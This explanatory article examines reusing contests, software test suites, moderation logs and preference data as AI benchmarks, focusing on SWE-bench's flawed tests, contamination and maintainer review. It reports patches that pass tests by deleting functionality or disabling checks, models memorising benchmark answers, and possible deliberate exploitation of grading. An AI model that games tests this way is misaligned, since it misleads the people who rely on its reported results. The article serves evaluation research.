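# Reusing software tests, professional exams, moderation logs and preference datasets to evaluate AI models

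## What does it mean to reuse an existing artifact as an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks together with a rule for scoring what a model does with them. People treat the score as a sign of something broader than the tasks, such as whether the model reasons well, writes sound software or avoids harm. When builders publish an evaluation so that others can compare models on the same tasks, it becomes a benchmark. Good tasks are slow and expensive to write, so builders often reuse existing material, including school contests, professional licensing exams, software projects' automated tests, content moderators' records, and the human judgements that companies collect to train chatbots. Each of these is an artifact, meaning something made for another purpose before anyone used it to evaluate a model.

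The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, is a simple example. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) gives contestants three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Contestants may not use calculators, a rule that appeared in MAA's *AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Competitions)* as early as 2002, so the question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that a language model's score on these questions would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

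Results for models from 2025 support the point. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran models on that year's AIME. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports how well some of the same models multiply, counting an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits are right. The multiplication figures below come from runs at the highest reasoning setting, which lets a model reason at length before answering.

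| Model | AIME 2025 | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 42.2% |

GPT OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are 2.5 points apart on the contest and 45 points apart at multiplication. GPT-5 does well at both, but its multiplication score drops to 14.2% at the minimal reasoning setting. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, saw a similar weakness in addition. They asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

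Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that commercial models have since improved at arithmetic and often hand large calculations to a tool, though they still make mistakes. An AIME score could not have revealed the earlier weakness or the improvement, because the contest never requires that kind of arithmetic.

### Validity and what threatens it

Psychologists worked on this problem long before language models existed. They call the attribute a score is meant to measure, such as arithmetic skill or anxiety, a construct. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains that constructs can't be observed directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the construct.

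Early testers called a test valid for whatever it predicted, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). This works for a test that predicts exam grades, for example, but many attributes have no single outcome to check against. For those, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that the interpretation of a test should rest on a whole pattern of evidence. The current *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use.

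On this definition, validity applies to a particular interpretation and use of test scores, not to the test itself. The claim "The AIME is valid" is incomplete without stating what someone wants to conclude from the score and what they want to do with it. MAA may have excellent grounds for using the AIME to pick students for a harder contest, but those grounds do not carry over to a claim about a language model. The *Standards* require whoever proposes the new use to provide new evidence for it.

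Samuel Messick, a psychologist who did much to shape the modern view of validity, named two main ways an interpretation of a test score can fail. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out important parts of what the score is taken to measure. For example, an AIME score read as a measure of general mathematical ability has this problem because the AIME doesn't test arithmetic with large numbers.

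Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than what the test is meant to measure. The best-known case in AI is contamination, where the test items or their answers were in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer that an uncontaminated one has to work out, so the difference between their scores is partly due to prior exposure to the test.

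Balunovic and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for the AIME. They compared each model's score on the 2024 contest, whose questions had been online for longer, with its score on the 2025 contest. Because the two contests may differ in difficulty, they used human contestants' results to estimate the 2024 score expected for a given 2025 score. Many models beat the expected 2024 score by 10% to 20%, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, beat it by about 40%. The gap was much smaller on the HMMT, a less prominent student contest, which is consistent with fewer of its questions ending up in training data.

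Even a new contest can contain problems that are already online in some form. The same researchers found online problems similar to 8 of the 30 in AIME 2025, though these were mostly easy ones and made little difference to the results. By 2026 the contests had also become too easy for the best models, which solved nearly every problem. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks* how the MathArena project retired its competition benchmarks for both reasons and moved to questions from recent research papers.

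### Four kinds of artifact

**Software tests.** Programmers write a test suite for their own project, and it helps the maintainers decide whether to accept a change. Many of the tests are regression tests, which run automatically after a change and fail if something that used to work no longer does. Benchmark builders take a past change, give a model the task that the human programmer had, and run the tests on the model's code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes one such benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which the model has to pass new tests for a feature without breaking what already worked. The share of tasks that a model passes then serves as a measure of its skill at software engineering.

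**Professional exams.** A licensing body sets an exam to help decide whether someone with professional training may practise. Evaluators give a model the same questions and report the percentage it gets right as a measure of medical or legal knowledge, and sometimes of readiness for the work. They reuse contests such as the AIME in much the same way, although AIME scores help decide who is invited to a further contest rather than who gets a licence.

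A moderation log records which posts or conversations an online platform's moderators flagged, removed or labelled, and under which rule. The moderators were deciding whether an item could stay up on that platform. When the log is reused as an evaluation, their decisions become the answer key, and a model that agrees with them gets credit for recognising harmful content.

AI developers build preference datasets by showing people, or sometimes another model, two responses to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer. They use these pairs to train a reward model to score responses as people would, then use its scores to train a chatbot. Evaluators can hold some pairs back and count how often a model picks the preferred response. They may read the result as a measure of how well the model tracks human preferences or, more ambitiously, of helpfulness or harmlessness. Bean and colleagues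 single out harmlessness as a construct with a contested definition, which makes it hard to say what a high score establishes.

### What changes when the use changes

Testing specialists call this "repurposing", which Wendler and Powers (2009), in *What Does It Mean to Repurpose a Test?*, define as giving a test to people, or for purposes, other than those it was designed for. In AI evaluation, it helps to divide repurposing into four possible changes: the test-taker, the construct, the scoring and the decision. Using the AIME to evaluate AI models involves all four.

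Its normal test-taker is a student who has already done very well in an easier contest; MAA invites at least the top 5% of scorers from one qualifying contest and the top 2.5% from another. Nobody needs to check whether such a student can multiply. In people, as Bie and colleagues put it, arithmetic and advanced mathematics are clearly related and strongly ordered, with arithmetic as part of the foundation. Exam writers can rely on that order and leave the foundation untested. Language models do not follow it, so the omission that was harmless for students becomes a gap in the evidence. (Whether equal scores mean the same thing in different groups of test-takers is what psychometricians study under the name of measurement invariance.)

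Reuse also changes what the score is taken to measure. The MAA describes the contest as further challenge and recognition for students of exceptional mathematical ability, with problems that can all be solved using pre-calculus methods. AI developers treat the score as evidence of mathematical reasoning and don't mention school level.

A student takes the AIME once, and MAA multiplies the score by 20 and adds it to the student's score from the qualifying contest. Balunovic and colleagues had each model answer every question four times and averaged the results. A program extracted the final answer from the model's text, a second model checked whether that answer matched the official one, and a person reviewed the cases where the program and the second model disagreed. These checks were needed because, with 30 questions, a few errors in reading the answers can visibly change a score. Students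 taking the AIME don't lose points to this kind of extraction error.

The decisions based on the results change most. Students' results help decide who goes on to the national olympiads, while models' results go into public rankings. The makers of Phi-4-reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3 all cited MathArena results when they released those models.

Software tests keep their basic scoring when they are reused, since code still passes or fails, but the results can inform a very different decision. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a set of coding tasks scored by such tests as part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking dangerous capabilities. In that framework, the ability to complete software engineering tasks without help was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. Tests that programmers wrote to protect their own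 code were now used as evidence of how risky a model might be. OpenAI later dropped the benchmark, and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives as one reason that some of the tests reject correct solutions.

A preference dataset stays close to its original purpose when a developer trains a reward model on some of the pairs and checks how often the model agrees with the preferences in the rest. Citing that agreement rate as evidence that a chatbot has good values is a bigger change, because both the construct being measured and the decision being made are new.

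### How common reuse is

The best available count comes from a systematic review of language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues published in November 2025. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove clearly irrelevant articles, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark is meant to measure, where its tasks come from, how it is scored, and what its authors conclude.

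The review found that 38.2% of the benchmarks drew on pre-existing material. Its results section describes this material as "human exams and other pre-existing sources", while its recommendations describe it as "previous benchmarks or human exams". The results wording is the one to use, because that section counts the reuse of earlier benchmarks separately, at 42.6%, and a category that included all of those could not be only 38.2%. The two percentages cannot be added together, because most benchmarks mixed several sources. The 38.2% figure also does not separate exams from software tests, logs or preference data, so it shows that reuse is common but not how common each kind is.

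Builders who reuse material often take what is easiest to get, which statisticians call convenience sampling. In the results section, 12.3% of the benchmarks used only convenience sampling and another 27.0% used it in part, for a total of 39.3%. The recommendations give 27.0% as the total. On either figure, a substantial minority of benchmarks rely on someone else's earlier choice of questions, which is the weakness in the AIME example.

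Of the articles, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. The reviewers counted even weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. The percentage covers all 445 benchmarks, including those with newly written tasks. The reviewers found that only 23 articles compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, while 119 benchmarks were realistic in themselves.

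These numbers are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a difference of a few points between categories means little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, including some of the evaluations developers rely on most. It ends with a checklist for people who build benchmarks, which includes reporting the strengths and limitations of any dataset they adapt.

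## How do a project's software tests become a coding benchmark, and where do they grade wrongly?

Most open-source projects keep their code in a public repository on a site such as GitHub. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a description of the problem. A contributor with a solution then submits a pull request, which contains a patch (a set of edits to the code) and usually some new or changed tests. The maintainers read the patch, ask for changes, run the tests, and merge the patch into the project once they accept it.

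The new tests check that the change does what its author intended, while the project's regression tests check that existing behaviour still works. Contributors usually write the new tests with the finished patch in front of them, so a test may well call a function by the name that the patch happens to give it. This is harmless within the project, where no other solution has to pass the test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that such tests validate one specific change, and that some correct solutions could fail them. Gaps in the tests also do limited damage within the project, because a maintainer reads the code before merging it.

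A benchmark removes both safeguards because it uses tests written with one patch in mind to grade many different patches, and nobody reads the code. The tests can therefore fail a correct patch (a false reject) or pass a wrong one (a false accept).

### From a merged fix to a benchmark task

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the design that most benchmarks of this kind follow. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of its changes. They kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

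In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. The issue runs to 195 words on average and the codebase to 438,000 lines. The model sees neither the tests nor the human-written fix, which is called the reference patch. It edits the code, and the benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the result:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. They check whether the model has resolved the issue, and every task has at least one.
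- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch. They are regression tests, and the median task has 51 tests of this kind.

The model gets credit for a task only if its patch passes every test in both groups, so a patch that fails one test out of 52 scores zero. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

Some of those failures came from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many issue descriptions were vague, and that some tests were too specific or had little to do with the issue. In 2024 the company had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500, which it published as SWE-bench Verified.

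The filter also narrowed what the benchmark covers. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the reviewers expected an experienced engineer to finish about 90% of the remaining tasks within an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. So even with perfect tests, a high score would mainly show skill at small, clearly described repairs to a few famous Python projects.

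### A precedent in automated program repair

Researchers encountered unreliable test verdicts long before language models could write patches. Automated program repair systems such as GenProg took a program with a known bug and a set of tests, tried many small edits, and accepted any patch that made the tests pass. GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found a correct one for only 2 of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches even produced the right output on the test inputs. Some of the tests checked only that the program exited without an error code, not what it printed.

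The patches that did produce the right outputs were hardly better. Of 110 such patches from GenProg, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. The researchers built a system called Kali that could only delete functionality. Kali produced correct patches for 3 bugs and passing patches for 27, while GenProg produced correct patches for 2 and passing patches for 18.

Qi and colleagues concluded that tests that suit human developers may not suit an automated system that works with less context. A developer who wants a feature to work will rarely fix a crash by removing the feature, so project tests seldom check for that. The tests are designed for the people who normally write the patches, much as the AIME is designed for contestants who can already multiply.

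*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues) identified a related flaw in the early evaluations, which used the same tests to guide the repair and to judge the result. They therefore could not distinguish a correct patch from one that merely fitted the tests. The same study found that novice human programmers also wrote patches that fitted the tests too closely, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

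SWE-bench partly addresses this by hiding the tests, so a model can't keep trying edits until one passes, but hiding a test doesn't change what it checks.

### Correct patches that fail

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks, so it selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

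The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for functionality missing from the task description. A further 5.1% had various other problems.

One of the overly strict cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make a diagram generator read type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The reference patch happens to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. A model that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails, because the test file stops with an import error before any test runs.

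This case also shows a weakness in how SWE-bench selects its tests. The test file fails on the old code because `get_annotation` does not exist yet, and it passes with the reference patch. The test therefore meets the fail-to-pass rule whether or not it checks for the bug. *SWE-Factory* (2025) calls such tests "error2pass" and recommends leaving them out of benchmarks, because they can make models look less capable than they are.

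An example of unstated functionality comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A pull request fixed three separate issues with one function, and its tests cover all three. The task description includes only the last issue, a missing root in an equation. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. It is normal for one pull request to close several issues, and the error arose when the benchmark paired the tests with only one of them.

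These flaws affect 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed these 82 and solved all the rest would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time, 80.9%. That is not a firm ceiling, because a model can sometimes guess or remember what a flawed test requires. Still, the gap between 80.9% and 100% was a poor measure of what models could not do.

The 16.4% includes only flaws that the audit could find, and the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved reliably. The tests for those tasks evidently accept some patches, but they may also accept incorrect ones.

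Brand and Denain, who work with the research group Epoch AI, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, were flawed. Of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, they inspected 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave about 6%, and extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%. OpenAI examined a wider pool, which explains part of the difference, but it also found a higher rate of flaws (59% against 35%). OpenAI's count deserves more weight because it covers more tasks and used far more reviewers per task.

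### Wrong patches that pass

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways that project tests miss errors. They may never run some of the code that a patch affects, or they may run it and accept a result that is only superficially correct. SWE-bench can also miss errors because it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. A maintainer would normally expect the rest of the project's tests to pass too.

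Wang, Pradel and Liu (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025) measured the effect of that shortcut. They took patches from three coding tools that had passed tasks in SWE-bench Verified and ran every test file in each project against them. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference patch passed, excluding tests that gave inconsistent results or concerned only coding style.

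| Tool | Reported score | Passing patches found wrong | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 26 of 311 | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 23 of 301 | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 19 of 265 | 49.2% |

Altogether, 68 of the 877 passing patches were wrong, or 7.8%. (The study's abstract gives this as a share of all patches, but the results show it is a share of those that passed.) One wrong patch changed how Django encodes session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor between pages. It passed the benchmark's tests, but Django's existing decoding function could no longer read what it produced. Django already had a test that caught this, but the benchmark didn't run it.

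Other wrong patches pass every test the developers wrote. To find them, Wang and colleagues had a language model write new tests meant to give different results on a passing patch and the reference patch. The results differed for 29.6% of the passing patches.

A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, because the issue may allow either behaviour. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the tools' scores by a little over 6 points. The true share could be much higher, because two thirds of the sample remained undecided.

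Another sympy task gives an example of such an error. Under a certain setting, when a user created an ordinary point, the library wrongly rejected it for having imaginary coordinates. CodeStory's patch switched the check off whenever that setting was active, so the library then accepted ordinary points but also points whose coordinates really are imaginary. Qi and colleagues had found the same kind of shortcut in GenProg's patches.

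In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write extra tests from the issue and the codebase, then reviewed by hand each case where a model's patch and the reference patch behaved differently. In one SWE-bench task, from the plotting library seaborn, a function has to handle missing values in either of two inputs. The original test only covers missing values in both inputs at once, so a patch can pass even if it crashes when only one input has them.

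In SWE-bench Verified, they found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tests, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. This rate is not comparable with the 7.8% above, because it covers only tasks whose tests were already known to be weak.

Yu and colleagues also found errors in the program that reads the test results. SWE-bench identifies which tests passed by searching the text that a test run prints, and when a result ran over two lines, the program could record a comment as the name of a test. A developer working on the project who saw a garbled test name could check the output. After Yu and colleagues repaired the program, they found that 79 patches SWE-bench Verified had recorded as passing were wrong. The repair and the new tests together changed the ranking of 24.4% of the leaderboard entries.

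Tests added to catch more incorrect patches can also reject correct ones. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on large collections of patches that the official tests had already labelled correct or incorrect. The tests that GPT-5.6-sol wrote caught 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones.

Some of those disagreements may come from flaws in the official tests. In a task from the web server Caddy, the official tests check the order of a list of addresses. The AI-written test accepts any order but requires an error when the list is empty. The issue mentions neither requirement.

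### Correcting a score for both errors

False accepts raise a score and false rejects lower it. Let *s* be the share of attempts that pass, *q* the share of passing patches that are wrong, and *r* the share of failing patches that are right. The true success rate is then:

true rate = *s*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *s*)*r*

Suppose *s* = 0.60, *q* = 0.08 and *r* = 0.05. Out of 1,000 attempts, 600 pass, and 48 of those are wrong, leaving 552 correct patches. Of the 400 that fail, 20 are correct. In total, 572 patches are correct, so the true rate is 57.2%.

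The value of *q* here is close to what Wang and colleagues measured by running all the developers' tests. The value of *r* is an assumption. OpenAI's audit counted flawed tasks, which is a different quantity from *r*, because a model can also submit a wrong patch to a task with unfair tests.

The tests misgraded 68 of the 1,000 patches, but the corrected score is only 2.8 points below the reported one because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out in the average. The errors still matter to anyone who relies on the individual results, for example to study which kinds of bug a model can fix.

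The share of passing patches that are wrong, *q*, is easy to confuse with the chance that a wrong patch passes. In this example, 48 of the 428 wrong patches pass, so that chance is 11.2%. The value of *q* depends heavily on how good the model is. Suppose the tests still pass 11.2% of wrong patches and 96.5% of correct ones, but a weaker model gets only 100 of its 1,000 patches right. About 101 wrong patches and 97 correct ones would pass, so *q* would be 51%. For a model that gets 900 right, *q* would be about 1%.

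A value of *q* from one model therefore can't correct another model's score. Older results fit this pattern. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined an agent that used GPT-4 and scored 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and judged 12.5% of its passing patches incorrect and another 9.8% incomplete. The total of 22% is well above the 7% to 8% for tools that scored between 53% and 62%, though the two studies identified wrong patches differently.

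### Models that have already seen the fix

The issues, tests and reference patches in SWE-bench Verified are all public, so they can end up in training data. Early on this didn't seem to matter much, because Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about equally well on pull requests from before and after 2023. Claude 2 resolved 4.9% of the older tasks and 4.2% of the newer ones when it was told which files to edit. But with scores that low, the comparison could hardly have revealed an advantage from memorization.

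OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1, which is correct. It had information from outside the task that it needed to pass an unfair test.

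The company then built an automated probe. For each task it gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests, and told it to find out what another model remembered. GPT-5 had 15 turns to try different prompts and could adapt them to earlier answers. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each answer revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions. The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and all three produced details that they could hardly have guessed:

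- GPT-5.2 received a task's identifier and part of its description, and reproduced the exact code change.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a patch to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a Django task. It gave details of the task description, the new pattern for checking usernames, and the line numbers of the change.

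This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but we can't tell from it how many points the exposure added to their scores. OpenAI published examples but no count for each model. A model may also benefit from having seen a patch that it can't recite.

Contamination and overly strict tests are hard to separate, for the same reason that `edit_only` revealed contamination in GPT-5.2. A model that solves the problem independently may fail an overly strict test, while one that remembers the original patch passes. As models memorise more of the benchmark, the remaining false rejections fall mostly on the models with the least exposure to it, and the ranking then favours memory over skill. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

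The task itself can also give a model the solution. *SWE-Bench+* counted 37 tasks in SWE-bench Verified where the issue or the discussion around it contained the solution, and treated passes on those tasks as suspect. Brand and Denain disagree, because people who report real bugs often suggest a fix and many projects ask them to. They have a point if the score is meant to show whether a model can handle ordinary bug reports, but the objection in *SWE-Bench+* is stronger if the score is meant to show that the model can find solutions by itself.

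### SWE-Bench Pro and its audits

The company Scale AI designed *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) with these problems in mind. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Scale AI published 731 of them, kept 858 private as a later check, and built the other 276 from code it bought from startups. The open-source tasks come only from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale AI expected that condition to discourage AI companies from training on the code.

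The benchmark excludes trivial edits, so the average reference patch changes 107 lines across 4 files. To make the tests less likely to reject correct solutions, people rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements, and named any new functions or classes that the tests expect. Such a list would have made the pylint task fair. Reviewers also dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

At first the new benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, looked much harder. Scale Labs reported top scores of around 23% on the public tasks, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's probe also found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch.

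Within eight months, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited the benchmark again and published the results in July 2026. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its codebase, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

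The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. An audit that starts from failures, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified did, can easily miss these tasks because they are easy to pass.

If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. We can't tell from the score alone whether it passed weak tests with incomplete work, guessed or remembered details that strict tests required, or deliberately exploited the grading.

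In October 2026, a team that included one of the benchmark's original builders released a repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). The team fixed 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, changing or removing 66% in total.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 | Correct patches fail |
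| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Incomplete patches pass |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
| Grading setup or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Correct patches fail |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

About half of the 66% comes from the grading setup. Many of those repairs stopped the benchmark from running a whole repository's tests when it needed only a few. Unstated requirements, contradictions and inadequate tests, the kinds of defect OpenAI's audit looked for, account for 190 tasks, or 26%, so the result roughly agrees with OpenAI's 30%. Similar faults turn up outside the SWE-bench family. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The audit looked for hidden requirements and overly strict tests, and it led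 to a corrected release.

Dan and colleagues edited the instructions to state whatever the hidden tests required, and almost never changed the tests themselves. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then had to solve the task from the new instructions alone. In a task from the security scanner vuls, agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, they followed the instructions and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No agent solved the task until the instructions said to remove the `.app` ending, after which all five systems in the comparison solved it.

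When the tests were inadequate, the team nearly always discarded the task. One discarded task came from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its tests covered only what happens when a new cache fails, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, failing four, and the weakest of the 11 systems resolves 87.2%. Faults in the benchmark, rather than in the models, seem to have caused many of the earlier failures. Even after the repairs, the models may have memorized solutions, because the public fixes are older than all the models in the comparison.

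## What does passing the tests leave unknown?

Better tests reduce the number of patches that a benchmark misgrades, but a pass still doesn't show whether the project would accept the patch, since maintainers care about how code is written as well as what it does. Nor does it show whether the model tried to solve the problem or only to satisfy the tests.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

For a study published in March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, put the first question to four people who actively maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects, out of 12 in the benchmark, supply 95 of its 500 tasks.

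The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR did not tell them who or what had written the patches, but it did tell them that the patches had passed an automated grader, and asked them not to mind if a patch came without tests of its own. The main analysis uses only patches that passed the benchmark's tests and counts all the others as rejected.

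Reviewers often disagree about code, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 of the human-written reference patches, which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. On this scale, 100% means that maintainers accept a model's patches as often as the reference patches. The test scores don't need this adjustment, because every reference patch passes the tests.

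The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and had its patch accepted on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

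The adjustment depends on an accurate baseline. Maintainers may have accepted some patches because they recognised them as ones their project had already merged, which would make the models look worse by comparison. The sample of 47 also leaves the 68% uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But even if the true baseline were 55%, the low end of that range, the gap would still be about 16 points.

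METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to one they would merge. They rated about 85% of the human-written reference patches as at least 80% of the way there, so many of their objections to those patches must have concerned finishing touches. Counting every patch that got at least 80% of the way as a success is more generous, but it still cut the models' scores roughly in half.

### Why they said no

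The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could in principle catch the first two problems, but not the third.

The mix of reasons for rejecting patches that passed the tests changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because much of the extra code, though it worked, was poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

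It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so this could be chance. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the quality problems. The review also wasn't fully realistic, because the maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from late 2025.

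Some newer evidence concerns a different standard, security. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reports a security vendor's test of that model on 200 tasks that required fixing real vulnerabilities. The model produced working solutions to 59.8% of the tasks but secure solutions to only 19.0%. These results don't cover style or conventions, but they suggest that code can still work without being acceptable.

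### Why METR found so few unfair rejections

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, which assumes that the tests never fail a valid patch. It checked this assumption by showing the maintainers 31 failing patches from 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one task (3.7%). OpenAI's audit, by contrast, had found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it reviewed.

Most of the difference comes from how the two samples were chosen. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model could not solve reliably, and unfair tests are bound to be common among such tasks. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, so most were probably ordinary wrong answers. OpenAI also counted every task with flawed tests, whereas METR counted only those where the tests had failed a good patch.

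METR's sample is also very small. Even if it had been random, one task in 27 (3.7%) would be compatible with a true rate between 0.1% and 19%. The tasks OpenAI found flawed make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is within that range. So METR's check does not show that unfair rejections are rare. Its main finding hardly depends on this, though, because correcting for the 3.7% rate gave similar results.

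### Grading scripts that are too lenient

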